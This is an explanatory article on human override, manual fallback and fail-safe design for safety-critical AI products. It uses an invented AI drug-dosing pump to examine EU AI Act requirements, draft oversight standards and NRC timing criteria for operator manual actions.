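# Human final authority and manual fallback in safety-critical AI products: validation criteria and fail-safe design

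## What final authority, manual fallback and a safe state are

Some products use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks on which people's safety depends, such as steering a car, dosing a drug or stopping a machine. Engineers call such a task a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risk to health, safety or property. The AI will sometimes be wrong or unavailable, so the products' makers usually keep a person in charge of it. Human final authority means that a named person can reject, reverse or stop what the AI does, and the product carries out that person's decision. Manual fallback is the equipment, procedure and trained people that keep the task going without the AI.

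*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US nuclear regulator, gives two reasons for keeping people in highly automated plants. People have to deal with events that no designer foresaw, and they are the last line of defence when the automation fails. Both reasons apply well beyond nuclear power, and both require that the person can do something useful when needed. Most of the design work goes into making sure of that.

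### A pump that is dangerous to switch off

In this invented example with illustrative numbers, a hospital pump feeds norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, into a very ill patient's vein. A sensor measures the patient's blood pressure. Every 30 seconds, an AI controller, a model trained on the records of earlier patients, uses the latest readings to reset the dose. A nurse who also has other patients is the overseer, the person who holds final authority while the product is in use.

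Similar pumps exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them as "physiologic closed-loop" devices, which measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response. The examples in FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) include systems that set the infusion rate of blood-pressure drugs from the patient's measured pressure. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six randomised trials of such systems, with 215 patients in all. In the trials that measured it, the share of time patients spent within their target pressure range was about 34 percentage points higher under automatic control than when staff set the dose by hand, and the share spent with pressure too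 low was about 18 points lower. The review found no significant difference in complications, but most of the trials observed patients for only two to four hours. The controllers in those trials also used older methods, such as fixed rules and fuzzy logic, whereas the invented pump uses a learned model.

Switching off this pump can hurt the patient. According to Pfizer's *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use*, the prescribing label for one brand of the drug, its effect on blood pressure ends within one to two minutes after the infusion stops, which is two to four of the controller's 30-second cycles. Sudden withdrawal can cause a marked fall in pressure, so the label advises clinicians to reduce the flow gradually. In an overdose, however, it advises them to discontinue the drug until the patient is stable. The right way to stop therefore depends on what has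 gone wrong, but a stop button wired straight to the motor cuts off the drug abruptly in every case.

### Rejecting, stopping and carrying on

People often describe products like this as having "a human in the loop", which doesn't distinguish between three abilities: rejecting an output of the AI, stopping the product safely, and doing the task without the AI. A product can allow any one of these without the other two, as three badly designed versions of the pump show.

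On one ward, the nurse can reject any new dose by tapping the screen but cannot take over from the controller. Shutting it off also stops the drug, and nobody on the ward has a chart or the practice to set the dose by hand.

Another ward has a pump with a good stop button. Pressing it makes the pump sound an alarm and hold the current dose for ten minutes, which is long enough for help to arrive. But the screen has no control for refusing an individual dose change, and no one on the ward can take over the dosing before the ten minutes run out.

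On a third ward, the nurses adjust norepinephrine by hand every day and keep an ordinary pump in reserve. They know how to do the job manually, but they have no safe way to take over from their AI pump, because it accepts no commands and unplugging it stops the drug at once.

The ability to carry on without the AI is the easiest to overlook because it lies mostly outside the product. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes "human override" (whether a person can overrule the machine) from "operational fallback" (whether the organisation can still do its work afterwards). If operators have stopped practising the task, switching off the AI removes something they depend on without giving them control.

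*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models an AI system as a program that may consult a person at certain steps. It counts a consultation as real only if the person's answer can change which outputs are possible, and the power to halt the program does not count. A system whose human can only press stop therefore computes the same thing as a system with no human, except that it sometimes produces nothing. The paper calls this "trivial monitoring". Its example is a route planner, which can show the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the first question about when to travel. All three have a human in the loop, but the human's influence is quite different in each.

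They also observe that correcting an output takes more skill than aborting a task. A person must be about as good at the task as the machine to correct it, but need only recognise an error to abort. This is a reason to give the pump a good stop function, since a tired nurse may well see that a dose is wrong without knowing the right one. The function works only if stopping the pump leaves the patient safe.

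Legislators have also begun to notice how loose the phrase is. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a UK parliamentary committee's September 2026 finding that the "mere presence" of such a human does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick, writing as an engineer, adds that an override gives little assurance if the person cannot use it in time.

### Approving, vetoing and taking over

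A person can hold authority over an AI in three ways, which differ in practice by what happens when the person does nothing.

If the overseer must approve each action, the system does nothing until they respond. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a nuclear example, in which an operator presses an "Execute" button before the system carries out each block of steps. Approving each action gives the overseer the tightest control but demands the most attention. The pump resets its dose 120 times an hour, or 1,440 times in a twelve-hour shift. No nurse could weigh each of those decisions, and one who tried would soon approve them by reflex.

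If the overseer has a veto, the system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the person rejects it within a set time. This takes far less effort than approving each action, but it works only while the overseer is watching. A nurse at another bedside, for example, still formally has the veto but can't use it.

The third way is taking over on request, where the AI works alone until it reaches the limit of what it can handle, then signals for a person to take control. The aviation researcher Amy Pritchett prefers this to constant supervision and argues, as reported in Aerospace America, that pilots need automated subordinates that "know their limits and when to call for help". Someone must decide beforehand what the pump does if it signals and the nurse does not come. Choi and Kim explain that the widely used scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE separates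 systems by who must respond in such cases. At the lower levels the human must carry on when the automation reaches its limit, and at the higher levels the system must. The overseer should also be free to step in unasked, because an AI that is wrong may not signal.

The names for these arrangements vary. The US nuclear regulator's guidance uses "operation by consent" for approval and "operation by exception" for veto, while MITRE, an American research organisation, uses "consensual" and "monitored". In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) use "human in the loop" only for approval and "human on the loop" for supervision with the power to interrupt. They expect real systems to mix the modes. The pump, for example, could make small dose changes alone, announce larger ones in time for a veto, and require approval for a new target pressure.

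Final authority, manual fallback and a safe state do not determine who is responsible for the result. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for a flight however much of it is automated, as Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* points out. A person can therefore be fully responsible for a machine while having very little control over it.

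### What counts as failing safely

A safe state is a condition of the product in which the risk is acceptable for a stated length of time. For example, keeping a patient on the last dose may be safe for ten minutes but unsafe for two hours, because the patient's needs change.

A fail-safe product enters a safe state when something in it fails. A fail-operational product keeps performing its function after a failure, though usage differs on whether it may do so at a reduced level. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that the car industry widely used these terms with no definition or with conflicting ones. They propose a stricter scheme, which gives the system a value o(f) for any combination of faults f. The value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, 0 if it is in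 a safe state without providing the function, and −1 otherwise. When o(f) is 1, the system is "fail-operational" if it still delivers the full performance expected of a fault-free system, and "fail-degraded" if it delivers less.

Applied to four possible designs of the pump, when the AI controller suddenly goes dead, the scheme gives this:

| What the pump does | o(f) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the flow of the drug | −1 | Fail-unsafe |
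| Holds the last dose and sounds an alarm, for at most ten minutes | 0 | Fail-safe |
| Switches to a simple rule-based controller that keeps the pressure in a wider range | 1 | Fail-degraded |
| Switches to a second controller as good as the first | 1 | Fail-operational |

Each class describes how a system responds to a particular fault, so the claim "our pump is fail-safe" is incomplete unless it names the faults it covers. Without that limit, one combination of faults that the design doesn't handle makes the claim false. Just 20 distinct faults can combine in more than a million ways, so carmakers commonly assume that faults occur one at a time.

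The class also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If one motor fails and stops applying torque, that motor has failed safely, but whether the car has failed safely depends on whether the other motor is strong enough to steer alone. Similarly, an AI controller for a drug pump that stops sending commands after an internal error may count as fail-safe in its supplier's test report, but the patient's safety then depends entirely on what the pump does when no new dose command arrives.

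The safe state is usually triggered by a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the AI during use and acts when a limit is crossed. On the pump, it could be a short conventional program that caps the dose, limits how fast the dose can change, and checks for a sensor signal that has frozen or dropped out. FDA describes "supervisory layers" that determine when a device moves between its automatic and manual modes. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. FDA's term "fallback mode" differs from manual fallback, which needs people. It refers to the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

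Oversight likewise takes more than having someone in the room. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that it is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign particular people to it and train them. They also separate real-time oversight from slower kinds, such as a developer watching for a decline in performance over many patients. The nurse oversees in real time and could not do the slower kinds from the bedside.

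### Built as specified, and good enough in use

Verification and validation both apply to final authority, manual fallback and safe states. Verification establishes that the product meets its specification, while validation establishes that it meets its intended need with real users in real conditions.

Suppose the pump's specification requires an alarm within two seconds of losing the sensor signal. To verify this, engineers pull out the cable a hundred times and time the alarm. It is never late, so the pump passes. To validate the pump, they would give it to a nurse with two other patients on a noisy ward, pull out the cable unannounced, and measure whether the nurse restores a suitable dose before the patient's pressure would have fallen far enough to do harm. The pump could easily fail this test while meeting every line of the specification. A validation criterion is a measurable pass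 or fail condition for a validation test, fixed before testing starts.

### Why AI makes an old problem harder

Most established methods for making machines fail safely start from a list of things that can break. Stolte and colleagues state that their definitions presume an adequate specification and a complete account of the technology's limitations, and they treat faults as discrete and distinguishable. A learned controller fits these assumptions poorly because it can give a harmful dose even when every component is working.

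If a patient is bleeding internally, blood pressure drops and the controller raises the dose until the pressure is back on target. Pfizer warns that in patients who have lost too much fluid, the drug can deprive the kidneys and other tissues of blood while the blood pressure reads "normal". The screen shows a steady number in the right range, the dose is plausible, and no fault signal appears, so a nurse inclined to trust the machine (automation bias) has no prompt to look further.

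A simple rule-based controller would make the same mistake, because pressure is its only input too. But an engineer could predict the mistake by reading the controller's rules, and a learned model has no such rules to read. Gaube and colleagues list opacity, probabilistic behaviour and drift (the change in a model's effectiveness over time) among the things that make AI harder to oversee than earlier automation. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in conditions that are new to it. In its closed-loop guidance, FDA offers no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

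PetroWiki credits Charles Billings's work on aviation automation with an older rule of cockpit design that automation should never fail silently. A learned controller can break that rule even when it is wired correctly, and a runtime monitor that measures only blood pressure would also fail to detect the patient's bleeding. Detecting it requires another measurement, such as urine output or blood lactate, or a nurse with time to examine the patient.

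## Finding out what the law requires of the product

The broadest law on human authority over AI products is the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any maker that sells in the EU. Its strictest rules, including the duty to build in human oversight, cover only the systems it classes as "high-risk". A maker therefore has to work out whether its product is in that class, what the rules require of the design, and when they start to apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the test for high-risk systems and the dates when the rules start to apply.

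### Deciding whether the product is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 6(1) deals with AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Most products with a safety function come in through Article 6(1), and their makers can check in this order:

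1. Is it an AI system? The definition covers a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The pump's learned controller qualifies. A controller that only follows rules written by engineers probably does not.
2. Does one of the product laws in Annex I cover it? The list is closed, so a product outside all of those laws can't be high-risk under Article 6(1).
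3. Is the AI a regulated product in its own right, or a safety component of one?
4. Does the product law require an assessment by an outside body because of risks to health or safety? Since July 2026, an assessment required only for other reasons, such as radio interference, no longer counts.
5. Is the product law in Section A or Section B of Annex I? Under Section A, the maker must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Under Section B, nearly all of them reach the maker only through the product law.

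For the pump, every step is straightforward except step 3, which needs an argument. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is in Section A, covers the pump. It puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest risk class, so an outside body must assess them.

### When a convenience feature becomes a safety component

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The July amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

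The maker decides the intended purpose through the technical file, instructions for use, promotional material and sales statements, under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. A brochure claim that the pump reduces episodes of dangerously low blood pressure would be good evidence that the pump's controller has a safety function.

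The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But Article 6(1b), also new, still covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever the maker intended it for.

The pump's maker might describe the controller as automation that saves nurses the work of adjusting a dose. The rules would still apply, because a wrong dose can deprive organs of blood, and Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion. A separate AI feature that dims the pump's screen at night would normally fall outside the rules, unless a malfunction could make an alarm unreadable.

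The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a closer case: an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas boiler to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction of the AI could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only plans heating times around the household's habits is not a safety component, as long as the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill.

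The boiler's classification therefore depends partly on what surrounds the AI. If a conventional sensor cuts off the gas when carbon monoxide rises, and the AI cannot disable it, the maker could argue that an AI malfunction wastes gas but harms nobody. The draft guidelines partly support this argument, since they require a danger that arises "in the product context" and is more than theoretical. The maker would still have to show that the cut-off works independently and covers every dangerous failure.

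The same argument fails for the pump, because a dose below the runtime monitor's cap can still harm a patient who is bleeding internally. If the monitor used AI, it would be a safety component too, because supervising another safety system is a safety function under the guidelines.

The European Commission published these draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026, before the amendments became law, and their wording doesn't exactly match the final text. The draft refers to failures that "could" endanger people or property, while Article 6(1b) uses "would" and doesn't mention property. So an optimisation system whose failure could damage only goods is harder to classify than the draft suggests.

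### What Article 14 requires of the design

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The maker can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it, to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated version of the provision, lists five abilities that the overseer must have "as appropriate and proportionate". For the pump, they would mean roughly this:

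- **(a) Understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it for anomalies.** The screen should show the dose next to the blood pressure over time. A dose that keeps climbing while the pressure stays level may be the only visible sign of internal bleeding. The instructions should warn that the controller can't detect bleeding itself.
- **(b) Remaining aware of automation bias.** The maker should avoid messages such as "patient stable" when the controller knows only the pressure, and should supply training cases in which the controller is wrong.
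- **(c) Interpreting the output correctly.** A nurse who sees a number must be able to tell whether it is the dose now running or one that the controller proposes, and in what unit.
- **(d) Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output.** The pump needs a control for refusing a single dose change and a way to run without the AI from the start. Nobody can take a drug back out of a vein, so reversing an output means returning to the earlier rate. That works for norepinephrine because its effect fades within minutes. With a longer-acting drug, the nurse would need the chance to refuse before the dose went in.
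- **(e) Intervening, or stopping the system so that it halts in a safe state.** A button wired straight to the motor would fail this requirement, whereas one that holds the last dose and sounds an alarm could meet it.

Point (b) of the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. A tired nurse can know about the bias and still accept a bad dose. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, therefore overstates the requirement when it summarises point (b) as "prevention of automation bias".

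Article 14 covers rejecting the AI's output and stopping the AI. It doesn't expressly require that anyone can continue the task afterwards. The ward described earlier, which has a good stop button but nobody to take over the dosing, could therefore satisfy point (e).

The hospital's own duties partly fill this gap. VDE explains that deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must suspend use if a risk or malfunction appears. A hospital can't safely suspend a pump in the middle of treatment unless it has another way of giving the drug, so the duty to suspend depends on a manual fallback that it doesn't describe.

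### Testing thresholds and backup plans

Article 9 requires makers to manage risk throughout the product's life. They must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. For example, a maker that can build in a dose cap can't instead rely on a manual that tells nurses to watch for excessive doses.

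The same article requires testing before the product goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the product's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring validation criteria, but the maker chooses what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

That choice matters because a criterion can be measurable and fixed in advance but test only the AI. To give an example with invented numbers, the pump's maker might require the controller to keep simulated patients within their target range for 85% of the time. A different criterion might require nurses to restore a suitable dose within four minutes of a sensor failure in at least 95 of 100 trials, which would test whether oversight works. Article 9 doesn't explicitly require the trial with nurses. However, VDE treats human oversight as one of the risk controls that the maker must implement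 and verify under Article 9, and the maker probably couldn't verify it without people.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Makers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They may achieve this resilience through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The second "may" makes such plans optional, so a pump that holds its last dose and one that switches to a simple backup controller could both comply.

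### No numbers in the law, and a standard still in draft

None of these articles gives a maximum response time, an acceptable error rate or a test method for human oversight. One version of the pump could have a stop button on the front and another could have the same function three menus deep, and both would have a way to stop the AI. A regulator could object to the second version on the basis of the word "effectively" in Article 14, but the article sets no limit on how many seconds stopping the AI may take.

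Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail. A product that conforms to a *harmonised* standard, meaning one the EU lists in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) pointed to standards then being developed by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and their international counterparts as the future guide to compliance testing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

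EN 18229 is the most important standard here, but older guidance points readers to the wrong part of it for transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) described Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE did the same two months later. By May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the current draft of EN 18229-1, covered only logging. It has clauses on choosing which events to record, storing and protecting the records, and logging events that help people analyse hazardous situations. For the pump, it would make sense to log every override, alarm and switch to manual control.

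Human oversight now has its own document, EN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that it covers much of what the Act leaves open:

- how quickly a person has to react, and what to do where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible
- overload and conflict among overseers' tasks
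- three kinds of oversight, namely continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event
- testing for automation bias
- functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and for moving to a safe state

The draft standard covers hiring software as well as drug pumps, so it can hardly prescribe one reaction time for both. Even after the standard is final, a pump maker will probably have to work out its own reaction time from how fast a patient deteriorates. The draft could also change after public comment, so the maker can use it to plan tests but can't yet claim legal compliance based on it.

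### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators did not tie these dates to the publication of standards, so makers can't count on another extension if the standards are late again.

A maker that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A pump model launched in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years. The exemption is less useful to a maker that wants to keep improving a learned controller, because a major retraining might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030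 in any case.

The route for the pump could still change. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws already offer equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. Those requirements could include Articles 9, 14 and 15.

Under a larger change that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, medical devices would move from Section A to Section B. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a simplification that "does not mean deregulation". The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the European Parliament wanted AI requirements fully integrated into product laws, but that the Council, which represents the member states, prevailed in the Omnibus talks and kept medical devices under both regimes. The association now hopes to win the change in the separate revision of medical device law. A pump maker designing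 for 2028 should plan to meet Article 14 directly and watch that revision.

### Machinery and the dispute over workers' protection

Legislators have already made this move for machinery. The Omnibus transferred the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to, say, a vision system that stops a robot when someone walks into its cell. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028, and either institution can take up to four months to object, so the Commission would need to adopt it by about the start of April 2028.

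The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that this leaves workers exposed in the meantime. Its example is a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure. The confederation says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards until machinery standards exist, but standards cannot create duties that are not in the law.

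EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, interprets the change differently in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The legislators said they aimed to reorganise the duties without removing them, and the essential safety requirements for machines still apply. But EUROGIP agrees that the real effect depends on what the delegated act contains.

The unions' case on timing is weaker than it first appears. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would not have applied to it before 2 August 2028. Workers lost a year compared with the original date of August 2027 because of the general postponement, which affects lifts and medical devices equally.

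The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also covers AI. It requires that people be able at all times to correct machines with self-evolving behaviour, and that software-based safety systems record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The forklift's brake might well leave a record under this rule, but the rule exists so that national authorities can check compliance, and it gives the driver no right to see the data.

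The unions have a stronger argument about what happens if the delegated act is late or weak. The AI Act's direct requirements would not automatically apply again, because machinery would still be in Section B. The confederation also fears that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude systems like the forklift's brake, which the present definition clearly covers because its purpose is to prevent injury.

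### How other sectors divide authority and fallback

Cars, aircraft and marine equipment are also in Section B, so the rules for those products largely determine who can overrule an AI and what happens when it fails. Nuclear safety law is not in Annex I, although AI used as a safety component in electricity supply can be high-risk under Annex III.

| Sector | Position under the AI Act | Who has final authority | What happens when the automation can't continue |
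|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Section B | The driver, who can override an approved lane-keeping system with the steering wheel or pedals | The system requests a takeover and, if the driver doesn't respond, brings the car to a stop |
| Medical devices | Section A | The clinician, with Article 14 applying directly from August 2028 | FDA guidance in the US describes a fallback mode that the device enters after detecting a fault |
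| Nuclear plants | Annex III, for some uses | Control-room operators, who under US rules must be able to start protective actions by hand | Operators can serve as the backup only if analysis shows that they have enough time |
| Aircraft | Section B | The pilot in command | Each pilot on a large aircraft has a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand |
| Ships | Section B, for marine equipment | A human master, who under the planned international code need not be on board | The ship enters a fallback state defined in advance |

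The rules differ most in how much authority they give the person. In a US nuclear plant, operators must be able to start a protective action, but once it starts, the system must complete it, so that nobody can cancel a shutdown halfway by mistake. The pump's designers could adapt this idea by letting any nurse stop the AI with one press but requiring a deliberate second step to switch it back on.

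Regulators are still adapting aviation law to AI. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

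Those later systems raise the hardest questions about authority. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi imagines an air taxi flying over a city when a thunderstorm blocks its route, communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor. Existing roles don't make clear whether the onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control should decide. Yi proposes that regulators sort decisions in advance into those the AI may take alone, those that need a person's confirmation, and emergency decisions that people review afterwards. No regulator has adopted this scheme, but it resembles the mix of modes suggested earlier for the pump.

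Rules for autonomous ships are further from becoming binding. Under the timetable the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agreed in June 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. The principles agreed for the code make one human master responsible for a ship at any given time, however autonomous it is, and require that the master have the means to intervene. A master ashore cannot intervene if the data link fails, so the ship must be able to reach its fallback state without help.

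## Deciding which safety decisions a person can hold

A maker that relies on a nurse to catch the pump's errors has to show that a nurse can. The most developed method for showing this comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether workers could replace a physical safeguard.

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables for both safety equipment and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to separate such cables, for example with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material was found to fail sooner than it should. Some plants, without first asking the NRC, planned to compensate by sending workers to open valves and pull fuses by hand. When the NRC proposed a rule to permit this, the campaign group NIRS objected, noting that most of the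 400-plus public comments on an earlier draft had also opposed it. The NRC eventually dropped the rule because it would not have reduced paperwork much, but in 2007 it published its criteria for such actions in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852).

### Possible once, or dependable every time

The method compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the first cue to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. The time required covers diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the action, including fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked.

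The NRC calls an action *feasible* if people can complete it within the time available. An action is *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly, in somewhat varied conditions, with a high success rate. An action that a crew completes in time on only one of three attempts is feasible but too unreliable to depend on.

NRC's criteria cover most of what could make the difference. They translate to the pump like this:

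| Criterion | What it means for the pump |
|---|---|
| Time, with a margin | The nurse finishes before harm occurs, even after a setback |
| Environment | The nurse can read and work the controls in dim light and noise |
| Equipment | Whatever disables the AI leaves the manual controls working |
| Indications | The nurse can see that something is wrong, what to do, and whether it worked |
| Communications | The nurse can call for help from the bedside |
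| Portable equipment | The reserve pump and dosing chart have a fixed place |
| Protective equipment | The time required includes putting on a gown and gloves |
| Procedures and training | Written steps exist, and every nurse on the rota has practised them |
| Staffing | The nurse has no other duty in the same emergency |
| Demonstration | An ordinary team performs the whole task against the clock |

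Two of these are easy to fail without noticing. On equipment, the NRC warns that a fire can make a motorised valve jam itself too tightly to turn by hand. The pump has the same weakness if its manual mode runs on the touchscreen that froze when the AI crashed. On staffing, the NRC doesn't let a fire brigade member also count as the valve operator during that fire. A night nurse who carries the resuscitation team's pager has a similar conflict.

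### Where the factor of two comes from

A demonstration usually goes better than the real event because there is no smoke in the corridor and the crew knows that no one is in danger. The NRC therefore wanted extra time added to the demonstrated time, and searched for data on how much to add. It found none it could use directly, so it asked six specialists, whose backgrounds included plant inspection, reactor operation, fire risk and psychology.

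The panel met twice, in April and May 2004. It sought a margin that would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure", such as 95% confidence that people fail no more than once in a hundred attempts. For each scenario, the experts received the time a crew had supposedly needed in a demonstration and estimated how much longer a crew might need in a real event.

| Scenario | Demonstrated time | Estimated real time, as a multiple |
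|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses so that a fire can't open relief valves | 9 minutes | 1.1 to 4.3 at first, then 2 to 3 after discussion |
| Pull fuses after the valves have opened | 4.5 minutes | 2.1 to 6.6, with no time for revision |
| Two workers realign a cooling system | 24 minutes | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| The same, after the fire has closed three valves | 32 minutes | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The experts agreed on a factor of at least 2, partly to leave room for people to correct their own mistakes. They required the demonstration to include the worst credible circumstances, such as workers starting from the far end of the plant, and they did not allow the plant to pick its most recently trained crew and let it prepare.

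NRC says that the factor is an illustration and that analysts need not always use it. The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them changed their estimates after hearing the others. In the first scenario, one expert moved up from 1.1 to 2.1 and another came down from 4.3 to 3. NRC acknowledges that such panels can lose minority views or follow a dominant member. A factor of 2 is a sensible starting point for a hospital pump, but it comes from six experts' judgements about fires.

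### The nurse by day and by night

In this invented case, the controller cuts the dose far too low. The patient's blood pressure starts to fall, and a bedside alarm provides the first cue. If nobody acts, harm follows 360 seconds later.

By day, the nurse needs 90 seconds to work out that the pump is at fault and 60 seconds to take over and restore the dose. The time required is 150 seconds, so the ratio is 360 ÷ 150, or 2.4. At night the nurse covers more patients and has nobody to consult, so diagnosis takes 200 seconds. The time required rises to 260 seconds and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

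If the maker requires a ratio of at least 2, the nurse alone cannot be the safeguard, because the pump has to be safe on every shift and the night shift falls below that ratio. The nurse can still act in time at night, with 100 seconds to spare, so a maker that relied on one successful night trial would have wrongly concluded that the nurse was a sufficient safeguard.

To meet the rule, either the nurse would have to finish within 180 seconds or the pump would have to automatically delay harm until at least 520 seconds after the cue. Finishing within 180 seconds means diagnosing the fault in 120, perhaps with the help of an alarm that names the likely cause.

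Even the daytime result is somewhat doubtful, because the nurse is reacting to something that has already gone wrong. The panel's second scenario was of this kind, and half of the experts chose a multiple of 2.7 for it. At that multiple, the nurse would need 405 seconds and would fail by day too. The panel later decided that one margin could serve for both kinds of action if the demonstration was realistic enough.

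A ratio is also a poor measure for very short tasks. By day the nurse has 210 seconds to spare, but finishing a sterile procedure on another patient could take four minutes. The NRC considered requiring a fixed number of extra minutes instead of a multiple. A pump maker could require both a minimum ratio and a fixed margin, and the same reasoning applies to the warning a driver needs before taking over a car.

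### From fixed time limits to tested ones

An older approach was to write response times into a standard, as the American Nuclear Society (ANS) did in ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the standard's first purpose was to determine whether an operator could perform a given action or the plant had to perform it automatically. The standard divides the response into three intervals: from the event to the first indication, from that indication to the earliest action, and the action itself. It requires at least one minute for each separate manipulation. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes the times in the 1994 edition as minimum values for plant design, unsuitable for setting how fast operators should work.

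Counting manipulations helps check the time estimate for the pump. The nurse may have to silence the alarm on one screen, leave automatic mode on another and enter the dose on a third. At a minute each, these steps would take 180 seconds instead of 60, and the daytime ratio would drop from 2.4 to about 1.3. The original estimate holds only if the nurse can complete all three steps on one screen.

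Makers of other products could borrow another of the standard's rules. As quoted in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), it lets operators perform a safety action only if a single error in one manipulation doesn't take the plant outside its design requirements. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5 makes that kind of error, so under this rule the pump would have to catch it.

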